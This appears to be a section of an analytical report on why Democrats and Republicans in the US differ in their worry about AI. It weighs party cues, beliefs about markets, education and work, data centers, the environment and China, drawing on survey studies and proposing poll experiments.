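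Who is in power may affect people's worry about AI as well as their confidence in regulators. Republicans were the more worried party under Biden, and Democrats caught up under Trump. That could be sensible, because a technology is more dangerous if the people overseeing it are incompetent. But the president is the same for every question in a poll, so this can't explain why the partisan gap in Annenberg's summer survey was much wider on AI's harm to the environment than on its harm to privacy. It also doesn't easily explain the change in confidence in companies, because the 2024 election didn't replace them, although they did move closer to Trump.

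If partisans' views depend more on which party holds power than on cues from leaders, opinion should shift around an inauguration, even among people who don't know what the new president thinks about AI. Pollsters could also ask about state governments. Democrats in California and Texas hear the same national leaders, but only those in California have a Democratic governor. If California Democrats had much more confidence than Texas Democrats in their state to regulate AI, and Republicans showed the reverse pattern, national cues would not explain the difference well. California's AI laws might explain it instead, so it would help to compare several states with few such laws.

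### Beliefs about markets and regulation

People who distrust big business or regulators can apply that distrust to AI without cues from a leader. State legislators seem to have done this in 2021 and 2022, when the two parties were similarly worried about AI but 29 points apart on whether it needed formal government regulation.

For the public, the main evidence is *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a study by the political scientist Sophie Borwein and her colleagues that later appeared in Public Opinion Quarterly. In November 2023 they asked 6,056 Americans and Canadians who would win and lose from AI, including whether it would help workers or replace them. They then used latent class analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups by the pattern of their answers. Magistro (2026), in *Mapping the Mindsets*, describes the four groups that she and her co-authors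 found:

- Complementers think AI will make workers more capable.
- Substituters think it will replace them.
- Skeptics doubt that it will have the effects people promise.
- Uncertains don't know what to expect.

Beliefs about AI predicted which policies people wanted. Those who saw it as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses to policies that help workers adapt. The beliefs also correlated with party and vote choice. They were measured only a month after Biden's order on AI safety, when few voters could have known where either party stood on AI, so cues about AI are unlikely to explain much of the partisan gap. Older cues could explain much of it, since party leaders have been shaping voters' views on business and regulation for decades.

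It is less clear which party benefits from such beliefs. According to Magistro, Substituters were more likely to support heavy AI regulation and taxes on automation, which sound Democratic, but also limits on immigration, which sound Republican. A politician from either party could appeal to them.

Stable beliefs about markets also can't easily explain a changing gap. Concern about AI fell among Republicans and rose among Democrats within two years, and such beliefs rarely change that fast. They could still have contributed if people came to see AI less as a strange technology and more as an industry, but then people's view of AI would have had to change first.

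In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) found little sign that such beliefs matter. In December 2025 they surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each person saw nine pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. The proposals varied at random in whether they aimed at safety or innovation, whether governments or technology firms wrote the rules, and whether the rules were national or international.

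People chose proposals aimed at safety 12 points more often than those aimed at innovation. The researchers had predicted that people on the left would be more supportive of government rules than people on the right, but ideology made no difference to which designs people preferred. Perceived risk predicted whether people thought AI needed regulation, but ideology did not. The researchers measured ideology with questions about income equality, public ownership and the government's responsibilities, which are exactly the beliefs that should matter if people judge AI by their views on markets.

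This counts seriously against the idea but doesn't rule it out. Only 2,012 of the respondents were American, and an average across seven countries could hide a division in one of them. Left and right also don't correspond exactly to Democrats and Republicans. The analysis of general support for regulation held perceived risk constant, so if left-wing beliefs make people see more risk, and that makes them want regulation, the analysis would attribute the whole effect to perceived risk. This last problem doesn't affect the choices between proposals.

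*Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI*, a Canadian study of 1,100 local politicians and 5,510 of their constituents, gives some reason to doubt that people simply copy politicians' beliefs about AI. The politicians mostly expected AI to complement workers, while citizens were more likely to expect it to replace workers. However, local politicians have much less influence on opinion than national party leaders.

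Existing beliefs and party cues usually push a person the same way, so the most informative people to study are those they push in different directions, such as Democrats who favor free markets and Republicans who favor regulation. Cues probably matter less if these people's views on AI follow their beliefs about markets, and more if their views move toward their party's after its leaders speak. Magistro is planning surveys that could help. The Russell Sage Foundation's *Tracking Americans’ Causal Beliefs about A.I. in the Workplace* describes four waves of 2,000 people each over 18 months, which will show whether the belief groups change differently in each party. With perhaps 700 people from each party per wave, only changes of about 7 points or more in the partisan gap would be distinguishable from sampling error.

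### Whether old divisions will absorb AI

Some political scientists expect AI to divide voters along existing partisan lines rather than create a new division. Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, illustrates this absorption view by comparing AI to trade and immigration, which the parties fitted into coalitions they already had.

Saunders distinguishes between political insiders and voters. Among donors, staff and policy experts, he says, disagreement about AI does not follow party lines. Reid Hoffman, a technology investor, and Bernie Sanders both opposed Trump in 2024, but they are far apart on AI. Saunders thinks ordinary Democratic voters are adding AI to the things they already oppose. He was replying to the economist Arnold Kling, who expects delegates at the 2028 Democratic convention to boo anyone who speaks in favor of AI.

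Both writers think college degrees explain much of the partisan gap. Many Democrats built their careers and status on a degree, and AI could make it worth less. Saunders admits that this explanation fits the data badly, because older Democrats seem to dislike AI more than younger ones, whose degrees are most at risk of losing value. He also allows for a simpler explanation, that Democrats dislike AI because they associate it with Elon Musk and other allies of Trump.

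He argues that Republicans are instead angry about who pays for data centers. Voters in Festus, Missouri, removed half the city council over a data center. Either party could fit that anger into its program, Democrats by blaming corporations and Republicans by blaming distant elites.

The absorption view risks explaining almost anything. Greater worry among Republicans can be attributed to distrust of Silicon Valley, and greater worry among Democrats to distrust of corporations. Saunders recognizes this problem and offers a test of his claim that AI is a new division among insiders that could spread to voters. He thinks it could spread if unemployment rose by about two percentage points and people clearly blamed AI, or if the revolt against data centers kept growing. If either happened and voters still hadn't divided over AI within an election or two, he would conclude that the division had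 only ever been a quarrel among donors.

Absorption also involves cues from leaders, so it is not really an alternative to cue-taking. Political leaders helped tie trade and immigration to the parties, and Dolan (2026) writes in *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* that Borwein and her colleagues expect "political entrepreneurs" to exploit the divisions they found.

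### Jobs and education

Democrats use AI at work more than Republicans do, which might lead them to think differently about it. *The Politics of AI* (Bloom and Makridis, 2026) studied 17,369 American workers whom Gallup surveyed repeatedly in 2024 and 2025. By the end of 2025, 27.8% of Democrats and 22.5% of Republicans used AI at least a few times a week.

The next table shows the difference over the whole period, first for all workers and then for workers who are similar in various ways.

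| Workers compared | Democrats' frequent use minus Republicans', in points |
|---|---|
| All workers | 4.8 |
| Similar age, sex, race and family situation | 4.1 |
| Similar education | 0.8 (not significant) |
| Similar occupation | 1.6 |
| Similar industry | 2.3 |
| Similar in all of these ways | −2.1 |

Education accounts for most of the difference, and the arithmetic is simple enough to check. Graduates were 16.2 points more likely than workers with no college education to use AI often, and workers with some college were 5.3 points more likely. Among Democrats, 57% had a degree and 23% had some college, compared with 30% and 30% of Republicans. Education should therefore produce a difference of

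(0.57 − 0.30) × 16.2 + (0.23 − 0.30) × 5.3 = 4.0 points

which leaves 0.8 of the original 4.8. Once workers also had similar jobs, Republicans were slightly more likely to use AI.

By the same arithmetic, education is a poor explanation for the large gaps in worry. The share of graduates differed by 27 points between the parties in this sample. For education alone to produce YouGov's 24-point gap on whether AI's risks are very serious, graduates and everyone else would have to differ in their answers by 24 / 0.27, or about 89 points. A gap of 5 or 6 points would require a difference of about 20 points, which is at least possible.

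*What is Work For?* (2026), a study of workers in four countries, found that those who reported more exposure to AI in their own jobs had more favorable views of its wider effects. If exposure caused those views, Democrats' greater use of AI should make them less worried than Republicans. This effect could have added at most a little to Republicans' greater worry in 2023, because the parties' rates of frequent use were less than 4 points apart even in 2024. The study shows only a correlation, and people who like AI may seek out jobs that use it.

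Through 2025, Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to expect to lose their own jobs to AI within five years. In a later version of their paper, Bloom and Makridis report that a gap of 4.2 points had appeared by early 2026 and that differences in education and work did not explain it. In the Harris Poll that Axios published in May, 40% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans expected AI to harm their careers and pay.

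Few people change their education or occupation within a few months, so something else must have opened that gap. Trump had already been president for a year, so his return to power doesn't explain the timing very well either. Cues from leaders might explain it, but so might news about layoffs, if Democrats paid more attention to that news than Republicans did.

To separate the effects of work from those of leaders' cues, researchers can compare Democrats and Republicans with the same education and similar jobs, as Bloom and Makridis did. Any gap that remains needs another explanation. Researchers have made this comparison for AI use and fear of job loss, but it would be even more useful for beliefs about catastrophic risk.

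### Data centers, the environment and China

People may also base their view of AI on a view they already hold about a related issue. In January 2026, Pew Research Center asked 8,512 adults about the effects of data centers. *How Americans view data centers’ impact in key areas* (2026) reports the share of each party who said data centers were mostly bad for each of the following.

| Data centers are mostly bad for | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
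|---|---|---|---|
| The environment | 50% | 31% | 19 |
| The quality of life of people nearby | 37% | 24% | 13 |
| Home energy costs | 44% | 33% | 11 |
| Local jobs | 18% | 12% | 6 |
| Local tax revenue | 15% | 10% | 5 |

The gap is widest on the environment, which already divided the parties, and liberal Democrats account for most of it. Among Democrats, 66% of liberals thought data centers were bad for the environment, compared with 38% of moderates and conservatives, a share not much higher than among Republicans. People may simply be applying their existing environmental views, which would produce this pattern. But liberal Democrats may also be the voters most likely to hear and accept what Democratic politicians say about data centers, so following their cues would produce much the same pattern.

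The gap was similar by July in a Politico poll about having a data center within three miles of home. Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* reports that 53% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 33% of Trump's were opposed. It also reports that opposition had grown faster among Democrats, whereas in Annenberg's surveys it grew slightly faster among Republicans.

People's views of AI's energy use might also affect their view of AI as a whole. If Democrats hear or remember more than Republicans do about how much energy AI uses, the partisan gap on AI in general could widen without anyone hearing a party cue.

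Competition with China divides the parties in the opposite direction. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), 54% of Republicans and 34% of Democrats said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Fear that the country had fallen behind doesn't explain the difference, since fewer Republicans (30%) than Democrats (43%) thought China was more advanced. The greater importance Republicans place on leading gives them a reason to oppose a slowdown, however dangerous they think AI is.

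Leaders' statements don't explain this gap especially well, because both Trump and Biden treated AI as a contest with China. But Trump has talked much more about dominating the technology, while Biden stressed keeping it away from adversaries.

Opinions on related issues can't easily explain a partisan gap on whether AI might escape human control or destroy humanity, because people have no older opinions that apply to that question. Such opinions better explain gaps on data centers and the pace of AI development.

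A simple experiment could test how much these connections to other issues matter. Pollsters would ask half of their respondents about the environment or China before asking about AI, and the other half afterwards. If the partisan gap on AI were wider among people asked about the environment first, the connection between the two issues would explain part of the gap. Party cues alone would not produce that difference, because the environment question names no party or leader.

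### How a leader can use beliefs that people already hold

A politician may be able to widen the partisan gap on AI without changing anyone's views on the environment, China or regulation, just by changing which of these issues people think of when asked about AI. On Zaller's account, what comes to mind shapes the answers people give.

Annenberg's summer survey gives a rough idea of how large this effect could be. The partisan gap was 21 points on whether AI would harm the environment and 9 on whether it would make children less safe online. Suppose that a quarter of each party judges AI by its effect on the environment and the rest by its effect on children. The gap on AI overall would be

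0.25 × 21 + 0.75 × 9 = 12 points

If politicians then talked so much about power plants that the proportions reversed, it would be

0.75 × 21 + 0.25 × 9 = 18 points

The gap would grow by 6 points even though nobody had changed their view of either harm. Real people weigh many things at once, but the gap would still grow.

Trump's posts in September 2026 tied AI to climate warnings, which most Republicans already discount, and to China, which most of them want to beat. Hawley has instead presented AI as something that threatens working people and enriches an elite. Both framings let Republicans judge AI by what they already believe, but they lead to opposite conclusions.

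An experiment could separate the effect of leaders' cues from that of existing beliefs by varying the two independently, as Van Boven and his colleagues did with climate policies. Everyone would read about the same safety test for AI models, but some would read that it protects workers and families, and others that it protects the country from China. The proposal would also be randomly attributed to Republicans, to Democrats or to nobody. If the partisan gap depended on the description regardless of who made the proposal, existing beliefs would be the better explanation. If the gap depended only on the party named, leaders' cues would explain it better. If the description mattered mostly when the proposal came from a person's own party, leaders would be choosing which of their voters' beliefs to apply to AI.
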